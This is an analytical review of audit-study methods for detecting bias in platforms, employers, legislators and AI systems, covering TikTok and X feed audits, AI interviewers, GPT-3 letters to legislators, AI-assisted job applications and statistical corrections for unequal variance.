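In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok's main feed treated the two American parties alike. They also describe the work in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. Each week from late April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account first watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers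 wiped the phones between weeks. They attempted 567 runs and kept 323, losing the rest to problems such as dropped connections and accounts that TikTok flagged as bots.

The accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos. Those trained on Republican content received about 11.5% more material from their own side than those trained on Democratic content. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the other side than the Republican accounts did, most of it attacks on Democrats. Differences in likes, comments, shares and follower counts did not explain the skew.

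The two groups of accounts had watched different videos, so this was not a matched-application test. The researchers matched the training channels by followers and likes, but the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. TikTok's system could be responding to that difference, or to the supply of partisan videos, even if it has no rule about party. Ibrahim and colleagues establish that exposure was uneven for these accounts but leave open whether anyone designed it that way.

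Morosini and colleagues separated identity from behaviour in an audit of X. They created 14 personas from census data and a survey of political types, and ran 80 accounts for each, or 1,120 in all, from 5 to 28 November 2024. GPT-4o read every post that an account saw and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. All 80 accounts of a persona used the same instructions. Twenty kept the original profile, while three other groups of 20 changed only the stated age, a name that suggested the owner's sex, or the apparent location. The quantity of interest is

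Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

where S is the signal in the profile, π is the fixed way of behaving, and Y is an outcome such as how much more toxic content the account sees in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. This is the τ of a résumé study, calculated separately for each kind of user.

Averaged over all personas, the signals made little difference. Two of 18 effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at that level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Joint tests across all personas also found more variation than chance would explain for all six outcomes. The same signal seems to have pushed different users' feeds in different directions. But 20 accounts in each group are too few to identify reliably which users the signal affected,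 and Morosini and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

Their comparison of the two feeds gave clearer results. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed, and their share was 39% higher in the algorithmic feed. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed, and their share was 23% higher in the algorithmic feed, while the share of left-leaning posts showed no clear change. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures reflect both ranking and a wider choice of posts. Each account had picked whom to follow from X's own suggestions, so the chronological feed was not a neutral baseline.

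A null result from automated accounts can mean that the platform never recognised the intended identity. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports that in a pilot, accounts that only watched partisan videos did not develop clearly political feeds. The researchers also had the accounts search for partisan channels, then checked the recommendations before starting the main test. The choice of device matters too. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that earlier audits of TikTok mostly used its website, although the platform is best known as a phone app. All the accounts in the two election audits were new, so the results may not hold for people who have used a platform for years.

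### Trials run with the deployer

An invented applicant can't start a job, so no outside test could show whether people hired through an AI system stay in their jobs. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) answered that question in *Voice AI in Firms* by working with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company. The company was hiring for 48 entry-level customer-service postings in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and the experiment randomly assigned these applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

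Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, so the trial tested AI only as an interviewer. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. Professional recruiters had not predicted these increases. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants picked the AI when they could choose. But technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones.

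These averages do not show whether the AI treated men and women, or any other groups, alike. They also come from one company testing its own product. Jabarian and Henkel registered their research plan in March 2025, five months before the August version of the paper, which limits how freely they could pick favourable outcomes afterwards. But registration does not affect which companies agree to take part, and a firm that expects embarrassing results can decline. Morosini and colleagues make a similar point about experiments that X and Meta have run on their own users, which give the strongest causal evidence but are rare and happen only when the platform chooses to run them.

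| Design | Access | Independence | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Whatever any customer can see | No permission needed | Real product, invented customer, usually a short exchange |
| Volunteers | Whatever their own accounts show | No permission needed, but the data depend on who takes part and how carefully they record it | Real customers with real histories, whose traits researchers cannot randomise |
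| Automated accounts | Thousands of recommendations over days or weeks | No permission needed, but the platform can block the accounts | Real feed, invented and usually new user |
| Trial with the deployer | Internal records and later outcomes, such as who stays in a job | The deployer decides whether the trial happens | Real applicants and real decisions |

### What the law permits

Most large platforms forbid fake accounts in their terms of service. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking those terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Christian Sandvig and other academics planned to create false profiles on job websites to test for race and sex discrimination, and sued the government before they began. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington, D.C. concluded that merely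 violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. It dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research.

Morosini and colleagues overstate the effect of the case when they cite it as having allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms. DisputeSoft notes that website owners can still bring civil suits, and according to ZwillGen (2020) the decision does not bind courts elsewhere in the country. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people entitled to use a computer system do not violate the Act just by using it for an improper purpose, but left open whether contract terms alone can make access unauthorised.

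The law supports housing testers more clearly. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue over false information that no apartments were available, even though she had never intended to rent one. The law firm Spencer Fane expects chatbots to widen the pool of possible plaintiffs, since anyone can question one remotely and save the answers. It is less clear when organisations that run tests can sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court called *Havens* an unusual case and held that a group cannot gain the right to sue just by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct.

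The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed rescinding its disparate impact rule, which sets out a three-step test for claims like the one Open Communities brought (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026). Plaintiffs could still bring such claims, because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act itself in 2015, but the department would no longer have its own standard for proving them.

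The European Union instead requires the largest platforms to share data with researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not cover a landlord's chatbot or an employer's screening software. Researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections, can ask for data that is already public. If a national regulator vets them and approves the project, they can also obtain internal data. Detailed rules for access to internal data took effect in October 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

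The data a platform supplies may differ from what its users see. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) checked for this by running automated accounts on TikTok and Instagram and comparing the posts in their feeds with what the platforms' official research tools returned.

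## How officials and employers respond to AI-written messages

In the audits so far, the AI system was the target. Other researchers have had AI write the messages and studied how people respond.

### GPT-3's letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, studied how American state legislators respond to AI-written messages. They write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that they were worried about astroturfing, in which a campaign poses as many independent citizens. In 2017, campaigns had flooded a federal agency with comments on its internet rules, but the manipulation was easy to spot because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A language model can make such a campaign harder to detect by wording every message differently.

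Undergraduates wrote letters that took a left-wing or right-wing position on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing or taxes. Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*, reports that the researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on 12 letters, one for each position on each issue. The model wrote 100 new letters for each position, or 1,200 in all. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023) adds that the researchers took common names from federal records and phoned about 30 offices to ask how much email they received, so that they could space out the study's emails and avoid looking like spam. A program alternated between student-written and AI-written emails. It sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 legislators, about five each, according to The Inter-Mountain's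 *Probably needs to be a law* (2023).

Legislators replied to 17.3% of the emails written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3. The gap of 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 11%, is statistically significant. On gun control and health care, the reply rates were almost identical. On education, GPT-3's emails got more replies than the students' emails, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the reply rate for GPT-3's emails was about 4 percentage points lower.

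Afterwards the researchers told the legislators about the experiment, and several wrote back to explain what had made them suspicious. According to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, some ignored any email whose writer did not claim to live in the district, and some knew their districts so well that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious. One legislator from a less affluent area said his constituents "write like they talk", so the formal letters looked like spam. A few emails contained obvious mistakes, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

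The New Republic also prints the openings of two letters against gun control, one attributed to a student and the other to GPT-3. Brookings prints the same two openings with the attributions reversed. One publication must be wrong, and the writing in the letters does not make it obvious which.

### What a reply shows

Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the message seemed credible, because a busy legislator would not answer one that was clearly robotic. But the gap between the reply rates for student letters (17.3%) and GPT-3 letters (15.4%) also depends on how often offices answer letters they suspect. Suppose every student letter passed as genuine, so that offices answered 17.3% of the letters they believed. If they never answered letters they suspected, they must have suspected 11% of GPT-3's letters. If they answered suspicious letters half as often as credible ones, the figure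 rises to 22%, and if they answered them 80% as often, it rises to 55%. The small gap is therefore compatible with offices suspecting about a tenth of GPT-3's letters or more than half of them.

At least one legislator answered a letter that looked wrong. Gothamist reports that the recipient of Rebecca Johnson's email agreed with her about guns, asked whether Rebecca was really her name and proposed a meeting. That reply counts the same in a reply rate as the warm one another legislator sent to "Margaret", an invented 15-year-old who supported abortion rights. GPT-3 also had particular trouble writing consistent right-wing letters on gun control, yet this was one of the issues on which it did as well as the students. Either few letters had such faults or many offices did not read closely enough to notice them.

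The students who wrote the human emails were not constituents either. A legislator who ignores unfamiliar names would have ignored both kinds of email, adding nothing to the gap in reply rates. The experiment therefore compares GPT-3 with students posing as constituents, and provides little evidence of how well an office can tell a real constituent from an impostor.

A reply does not show that the message affected policy. An office may answer out of courtesy and forget the matter, or it may never answer but still count the email. A former congressman writing in The New Republic recalls that his briefing memos before a vote usually included a tally of constituents' emails and calls. Studies of persuasion address whether a message changes the reader's mind. Better writing does not guarantee a better result. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025)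 reports that raters gave petitions written after the site added an AI tool an average of 3.12 for persuasiveness, against 2.46 for earlier ones, but the later petitions did not achieve more.

GPT-3 is obsolete, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model. A newer model would be much less likely to describe Rebecca Johnson as a father, and a campaign could give it local details and names from a voter file, which would remove most of the clues that legislators mentioned. But legislators now know that such letters exist and may trust all email less, which would hurt genuine constituents. The gap could therefore be smaller or larger today than in 2020.

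### Job applications written with AI

Employers have had more chance to get used to AI-written text. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities in spring 2024. Each wrote a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The researchers randomly assigned some to use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and blocked the others from using it. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application. They did not know about the experiment and thought they were helping to check how consistently the firm's recruiters graded, but they could ask to meet good candidates.

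ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third and raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations, mostly by improving the opening and closing paragraphs. It did not clearly improve the section on the applicant's motivation, which mattered most to recruiters, and it did not significantly raise the stated likelihood of an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues call the effect on interview likelihood negligible, but 137 applicants are too few to establish that. Their estimate is compatible with ChatGPT more than doubling the odds of a higher interview rating or reducing them by about a quarter.

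In a second experiment, 401 recruiters hired online each graded five of the letters. When asked which ones the applicants had written with ChatGPT, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Other recruiters who were told which letters involved ChatGPT did not mark those letters down, but they gave higher grades to letters written without it, especially the best ones. That last result rests on only four letters, two of each kind, so it may depend heavily on those particular letters.

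Disclosing AI use may also affect some applicants more than others. Fortune (2026) describes a test in which reviewers saw the same résumé under the name Emily or James and were told that AI had helped to write it. They were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. The reviewers may not have been employers, and the gap could reflect sexism unrelated to AI. To find out whether disclosure widens the gap, researchers would also need to measure it for the same résumés without mentioning AI.

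These experiments change one applicant's letter at a time, so they cannot show what happens when most applicants use AI, which may matter more. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui and colleagues used more than five million bids to compare how outcomes changed for workers with and without the button. Access made letters more tailored to the job and raised callbacks by 5.2%, though the callback estimate is fragile.

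Across the site, the link between a tailored letter and a callback weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could no longer tell who had made an effort. Employers relied more on the site's scores for past work, which may hurt newcomers. This evidence comes from real hiring decisions, but it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, because the workers did not get access at random and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. It suggests that an audit of a few AI-assisted letters could find a benefit that disappears once everybody sends them.

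### Applications that list AI skills

Other researchers have kept the writing constant and varied whether the applicant claims to know about AI, with conflicting results. Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, sent matched pairs of applications to 1,338 English firms from August to December 2022. Both applicants in a pair were economics graduates of the same university, but only one had taken a course on AI in business. Among the 680 firms that received the men's applications, 188 invited only the man with AI training to an interview and 8 invited only the other man, a gap of 26 percentage points in invitation rates. For women, the counts were 141 and 22, a gap of 18 points.

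These effects are very large for one university course. The applicants were only four real students, so the same man always had the AI training. If his application was better in some other way, he would have had that advantage at all 680 firms, and adding more firms would not have removed it. Drydakis asked 85 managers to score the applications beforehand, and they rated the two versions almost equally on business skills, analytical skills and overall quality. This suggests the applications were well matched, but it also makes the size of the gap harder to explain.

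Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025), in *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, avoided this problem by inventing the applicants and randomly adding AI qualifications to their résumés. They sent 1,185 applications to British employers in 2021 and found no significant effect overall. In marketing, 16% of the résumés with AI qualifications led to an interview invitation, compared with 7% of those without, and engineering showed a similar pattern. However, the researchers tested six kinds of job and two definitions of a callback, and *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026) warns against reading much into a few positive results among so many comparisons. Firpo and colleagues collected all their data before ChatGPT's release, and Drydakis collected most of his before then, so neither study is a good guide to how employers respond now.

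*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports newer evidence from a survey conducted in August and September 2025. In the survey, 1,725 people with hiring experience saw pairs of invented résumés and chose which candidate they would rather interview. AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 to 15 points, with weaker effects for graphic designers than for office assistants or software engineers. The recruiters had to choose one candidate from each pair, but a real employer can reject both, so a slight preference could produce a large gap in the survey and few extra interviews in practice. Microsoft, which sells AI products, funded the work.

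A correspondence study could test whether real employers share that preference. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other universities registered one, *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, and planned to send fictitious applications from February to August 2026.

### When software writes the reply

All these designs assume that responding takes effort. A responsiveness study, for example, treats a quick, long or personal reply as a sign that somebody made an effort. That assumption is weakening. Tech Policy Press' *Bots in Congress* lists constituent letters among the documents that AI could draft for congressional offices. Offices have a reason to use AI this way. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that, in experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, more personal AI-assisted replies increased constituents' trust.

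Suppose an office's staff answer 60% of emails from Jake and 55% of those from DeShawn, roughly the rates that Butler and Broockman found. The office then installs software that answers every email the staff don't. Both men now always get a reply, so the measured gap in reply rates is zero, although the staff treat them as before.

A faster reply can mean less help, as when software answers one person within seconds and a staff member takes three days to look into another's problem. Differences in speed between offices may also reflect which software they bought. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) found that people who received AI suggestions one sentence at a time took longer to write than people who received whole drafts, but felt more in control. Length is also a poor measure of help, because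 a model can write four courteous paragraphs as easily as one.

Researchers can instead measure outcomes that software produces less easily, such as whether the answer is correct for that person's case or whether the office then acts on it. In hiring, they can separate interview invitations from vaguer positive responses, as Firpo and colleagues did. An automated request for more information would count as a callback only under their broader definition. An interview invitation is weaker evidence of an employer's interest if the interviewer is an AI, since the employer can then interview almost everyone. The later decision to hire is still evidence of interest, but correspondence studies can't observe it because their applicants are fictitious.

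Software may also read the application. IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* cites a survey of about 1,000 US hiring managers in which virtually all used AI somewhere in the selection process. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade their cover letters, it consistently gave higher scores to the ones it had helped write, without being told which those were. An AI-written letter could therefore do better with an employer's software than with its recruiters, and a callback rate would reflect both.

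### Language models as research assistants

Researchers running an audit can use the same models to write the test messages and grade the replies. The models save them the most work in writing. Kreps and Kriner produced 1,200 different letters from 12. Using many versions of a message makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one version. Stephany and colleagues specified the age, sex, education and AI skills for each résumé, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fill in the job histories and check details such as whether a candidate's experience fitted their age.

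That procedure is risky because telling a model the trait under test may affect the rest of the text it writes, as the applicant's sex did in *Automating inequality?*. A model told that a candidate has AI skills might also write a more impressive résumé overall, and employers' preference for that résumé would look like a preference for AI skills. It is safer to have the model write the base application without being told the trait, then assign the name or qualification at random and insert it. Someone also has to read the results to catch applicants like Rebecca Johnson. If the target is also a model, researchers should vary which model writes the text, in case the target favours its own style.

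For grading, a model can apply one set of criteria to thousands of replies. Its mistakes affect the result in a predictable way. Suppose it recognises a share h of the helpful replies and wrongly accepts a share f of the unhelpful ones. If those rates are the same for both groups,

measured gap = (h − f) × true gap

If the model grading the replies recognises 90% of the helpful ones and wrongly marks 10% of the unhelpful ones as helpful, a true gap of 5 percentage points appears as 4. If these rates differ between groups, the grader can also create a false gap. Suppose half the replies to each man are helpful, but the model recognises 90% of the helpful ones sent to Jake and 85% of those sent to DeShawn. The study would then report a gap of 2.5 percentage points.

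This could happen if the name in the greeting affects the model's grades, so researchers should remove names before grading. It could also happen if officials use AI more often when they answer one group and the model gives AI prose better grades. AI-writing detectors are of limited help with this second problem. In the petition study, the detector flagged 9.4% of the petitions from before the site had its AI tool. Some of these may have been written with another tool, but others were probably false alarms. The most direct check is to have people grade a random sample of replies to each group, without seeing the names or the model's grades, and estimate h and f separately for each group.

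## What a gap between matched applicants identifies

If researchers grade every reply correctly and find a gap, they can conclude from random assignment that the names caused it, but not why. Most readers of an audit want to know whether the target is biased against a group. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that audits cannot settle this, because a gap and bias can each occur without the other.

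### Equal averages, unequal spread

A résumé leaves out much of what an employer cares about, such as how reliable the applicant is. Researchers usually hope that if two résumés match, employers will expect the same of both applicants on average. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, points out that equal average expectations are not enough for a gap between the applicants to identify discrimination.

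Suppose employers think two groups are equally good on average in these unseen qualities, but that one varies more. An applicant with a weak résumé is worth interviewing only if their unseen qualities are exceptional, and the more variable group has more exceptional people. An applicant with a strong résumé is worth interviewing unless their unseen qualities are unusually poor, and the more variable group has more such people too. An employer who uses one standard for everybody would therefore favour the more variable group when résumés are weak and the other group when they are strong.

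In the usual model, an employer calls an applicant back if the value of the résumé plus the unseen qualities exceeds a cut-off. This gives

callback probability = Φ((βX − c)/σ)

where X is the level of the qualifications on the résumé, β is the weight employers give them, and c is the cut-off. The unseen qualities follow a bell curve that averages zero in both groups, and σ is its standard deviation. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table compares a group with a σ of 1 and a group with a σ of 1.25.

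| Résumé | Callbacks, σ = 1 | Callbacks, σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the cut-off | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| At the cut-off | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above the cut-off | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The more variable group gains 5.3 percentage points in the first row and loses 5.3 in the last, although employers have nothing against either group.

The model fits fictitious applicants less well than real ones because fictitious applicants have no unseen qualities. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, notes that if employers all held the same beliefs and saw the same résumé, they would all make the same decision. The model can produce callback rates between 0 and 100% only if employers differ, for instance because each makes a random guess about what the résumé leaves out.

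In this model, a callback rate below 50% means that the résumé falls short of the cut-off. Most hiring studies have such rates, so the more variable group should have the advantage. Variance alone could therefore explain the gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found only if employers believed that Black applicants vary less than white ones. Neumark reports that early theorists thought the opposite more plausible, in which case the gap understates the bias.

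### Neumark's correction

The more that unseen qualities vary, the less a better résumé helps. In the example, improving a résumé from one unit below the cut-off to the cut-off itself adds 34 points to the callback rate when σ is 1, but only 29 when σ is 1.25. Neumark uses this to separate spread from bias. Set σ to 1 for white applicants, and let γ be the amount that employers add to their valuation of an applicant for being Black, which is negative if they are biased against Black applicants. Then

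callback probability for Black applicants = Φ((βX + γ − c)/σ)

Researchers need résumés of different quality for both groups. They can then estimate β and c from the white applicants' callbacks, and β/σ from the Black applicants' callbacks. Comparing β/σ with β gives σ, which leaves γ as the only unknown.

The correction assumes that employers give each qualification the same weight, β, for both groups. If employers discount degrees only when Black applicants hold them, the correction will count some of that bias as a difference in spread. Researchers can partly test the assumption when résumés differ in several ways, because a difference in spread should weaken the effect of every qualification by the same proportion. When Neumark simulated data that violated the assumption, the correction gave the wrong size for the bias but the right direction. The method also depends on the bell curve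 and on employers using a simple cut-off.

Most studies use résumés of a single standard, so the correction can't be applied to their data. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent both stronger and weaker résumés, and the stronger ones helped white applicants more than Black applicants. Neumark attributes this difference to greater spread among Black applicants, and his correction raises the estimated racial gap from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. But the data are also compatible with equal spread, in which case no correction is needed.

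Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination*, applied the method to ten studies that had the necessary data. All 13 of the original hiring estimates showed discrimination, but only six still did after correction. The table gives some of the estimates in percentage points, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) in brackets.

| Applicants | Original gap | Corrected gap |
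|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern men, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) |
| Indian names, Canada | −5.6 (0.7) | −10.1 (4.1) |
| Black names, United States | −3.0 (0.6) | −7.0 (4.0) |
| Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) |
| Turkish men, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) |
| Malay applicants compared with Chinese ones, Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) |

The first three are among the six that survived, although the American result is significant only at the 10% level. The Pakistani estimate barely changed and failed only because its standard error grew almost ninefold. The Malaysian reversal requires unseen qualities to vary nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay ones, which is hard to believe. The reanalysis therefore shows that many hiring studies cannot rule out Heckman and Siegelman's explanation, but it does not show that the explanation is correct.

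All seven estimates from the four housing studies held up. Neumark and Rich suggest that a landlord mostly wants to know whether a tenant can pay, which a short message can establish fairly well. An employer has to work with the person for years and learns much less of what matters from a résumé.

Whether to remove the effect of spread depends partly on what counts as discrimination. An employer who prefers one group because it seems more variable still treats identical résumés differently because of race. Neumark gives two reasons for separating this effect from other bias. He knows of no legal writing that treats it as discrimination, and the effect depends on which résumés the researchers sent, since the same employers would favour the other group if the résumés were strong enough. The first reason is weaker, because Neumark and Rich quote a US regulation that tells employers to judge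 individuals, not "characteristics generally attributed to the group", and how much a group varies is arguably such a characteristic.

### Scores and cut-offs in AI systems

An auditor who can see a model's raw scores avoids most of this problem. Unequal spread distorts callback rates because employers apply a cut-off, but an average difference in scores doesn't depend on one. Neumark makes a similar point about audits of price quotes, which he considers easier to interpret than audits of hiring. Some of the problem remains when a model answers in whole numbers from 1 to 5, because each step on the scale works as a small cut-off.

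The problem returns when a score becomes a decision. Kline and colleagues found a 2.1-point gap among employers, and Gao and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, but the employers contacted about 25% of applicants and the model accepted 91%. Because those rates lie on opposite sides of 50%, a group with 25% more spread would gain about 4.5 points with the employers and lose about 5 with the model, if the formula held for both. The two equal gaps could therefore reflect very different amounts of bias. The risk is smaller when a model accepts about half the applicants. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, where models shortlisted 56%, the same difference in spread would change the rate by about 1 point.

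Before altering any names, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score their 801 real applicants and compared how many from each group would pass at different cut-offs. When only a score of 5 passed, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise and the applicants had different qualifications, so the reversal is not evidence of bias. Still, an auditor who tried only one cut-off could have reported any of these three results, depending on the cut-off chosen.

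Auditors of a model can deal with this more easily than researchers who study employers. They can submit résumés of every quality, compare the full range of scores under each name, and calculate the gap at the cut-off the employer uses. Someone who tests a deployed system through an employer's website sees only the callback and has to rely on a correction such as Neumark's.

Models can also infer traits that an application never states. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify the race and sex of the altered applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended traits more than 90% of the time, so the names and pronouns worked as signals. But wording can reveal sex too, as in *Automating inequality?*. If a résumé's wording still suggests a man after researchers put a woman's name on it, the measured gap may understate how differently a model treats real women. When Gaebler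 and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the groups' relative pass rates changed little. The model may have inferred race and sex from the remaining text, or the groups' qualifications may have differed. Differences in qualifications can produce a disparity even if the model treats every matched pair equally.

A model may also fail to recognise the trait that a name is meant to signal. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models recognised race from names, and they acknowledge that weak recognition could have reduced the gaps they found.

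### What else a name signals

A name can also suggest class, age or foreign birth. If employers look down on names they associate with poverty, researchers comparing Black and white names may mistake that for a response to race. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, raises this possibility for Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. The study's Black names, such as Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal, seem to suggest a lower social class, while white names such as Greg and Matthew do not. A later study used Malik, Darius and Andre, which don't seem to suggest a lower class.

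Two studies of American state legislators reached different conclusions about how much legislators respond to what a name signals besides race. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence*, asked people what they inferred from names, then used names in emails to legislators. The names changed perceptions of class and migrant status as well as race, and low perceived class was related to reply rates even among names of the same race. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, used detailed public records to measure what each name could signal about class and political resources, and found no evidence that legislators responded to those signals.

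The different measures may explain the disagreement. A legislator reacts to the impression a name gives, which may not match the records of people who have that name, so Landgrave and Weller's measure is more relevant. But their result is a correlation across names, and names that sound poor may also differ in other ways.

The class associations of a name like Jamal are part of the answer when researchers want to know how employers treat people with that name, but they can mislead researchers who want to know how employers treat Black applicants in general, many of whom have names like Andre.

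Researchers can estimate the effects of race and class separately by using many names that vary in perceived class within each race. Vohra and Ravikiran used only five names for each combination of race and sex and say that they cannot separate class from race. Choosing names from the same years of birth, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, limits differences in apparent age. When age is the trait being tested, matching applicants on experience creates another difficulty. Neumark notes that if a 60-year-old and a 30-year-old list the same amount of experience, the older applicant seems to have suspiciously little for their age.

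Researchers can also state the other trait outright, for example by giving Black and white applicants the same occupation. That works only if the target sees the information before deciding.

### Signals before and after an email is opened

An official usually sees the sender's name in the inbox but learns other details only by opening the message. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* (Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos, 2024) explains how this can mislead researchers. Its main example is Butler and Broockman's experiment. Legislators might have ignored a sender named DeShawn because they assumed he supported the other party, so some emails mentioned a party. A racial gap among those emails would seem to show bias unrelated to party, even if some legislators had ignored DeShawn's email without opening it.

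Suppose 60% of legislators open every email and treat Black and white constituents alike once they read the sender's party. Another 5% open emails only from white names and reply to all of them. The remaining 35% open nothing. The reply rate will be 5 percentage points higher for white constituents, entirely because of legislators who never saw the Black constituent's party. They may have ignored him because of his race or because they guessed his party from it, and researchers cannot tell which from the reply rates. The gap therefore does not show that legislators discriminate by race even when they know the party. Researchers could test that only among legislators who would open both emails.

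Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos propose two remedies. In the first, researchers put both signals where legislators can see them before opening the email, for instance by naming the party in the subject line. This keeps every legislator in the comparison, but such a subject line would look odd for some traits.

In the second, every email comes from an address that gives no hint of race, and the message itself reveals both race and party. Race then cannot affect who opens the email. Since people who don't open it cannot reply,

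gap among openers = gap among all legislators / share who open

Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos give an example in which the gap among all legislators is 5 points and 55% reply. At least 55% must have opened the email, so the gap among openers is between 5 and 9.1 points. Researchers therefore know the direction and minimum size of the gap among openers even if they never learn who opened the email. But when few legislators open the email, the gap among all legislators shrinks and becomes harder to detect.

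A tracking pixel, an invisible image that reports when it is loaded, can narrow the range, but security software can trigger the pixel when nobody has read the message or block it when somebody has. The pixel also raises an ethical problem, because officials know that others can see whether they reply but may reasonably expect privacy about which messages they open.

Moving race into the message can also change the signal. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos cite an experiment by Kirgios and colleagues (2022) in which politicians were more likely to respond when women and minorities stated their identity explicitly, so a gap measured that way may not match one measured with names. A language model that receives a complete application in one prompt gets every signal together, so the problem of some signals being seen before others mostly affects audits of people. It could return if an office's software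 sorted email by sender and subject line before anything else read the message.

### From a first response to jobs and pay

In-person testers can continue past the callback to a job offer. Heckman reviewed three audit studies that did so. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 46 of 241 audits, and only the Black tester did in 14. The counts were 19 and 9 out of 197 in Chicago, and 7 and 12 out of 145 in Denver. Heckman saw only a slight preference for white applicants, because employers treated both testers alike at least 75% of the time. But in most of those cases neither tester got a job, and the gap in Washington was 13 percentage points. The results also seem to have depended a lot on the individual testers. In one Denver pair, only the white tester got the job in five audits, and there were no audits where only the Black tester did. In another pair, the counts were zero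 and ten.

Heckman also argues that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, whereas discrimination in the market depends on the marginal firm. If Black workers can find enough jobs with unbiased employers, biased employers elsewhere may have little effect on their wages. Kline and colleagues' results are somewhat consistent with this, since a minority of firms accounted for much of the discrimination. But applicants seldom know which firms discriminate, and searching for less biased ones takes time.

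A callback gap is a poor guide to a pay gap. Neumark and Rich point out that an employer who can pay a group less may have no reason to reject its members. Bias may therefore appear in hiring mainly where a minimum wage or equal-pay laws keep it out of wages. Models can also treat hiring and pay decisions differently, as GPT-3.5 did in Nghiem and colleagues' study.

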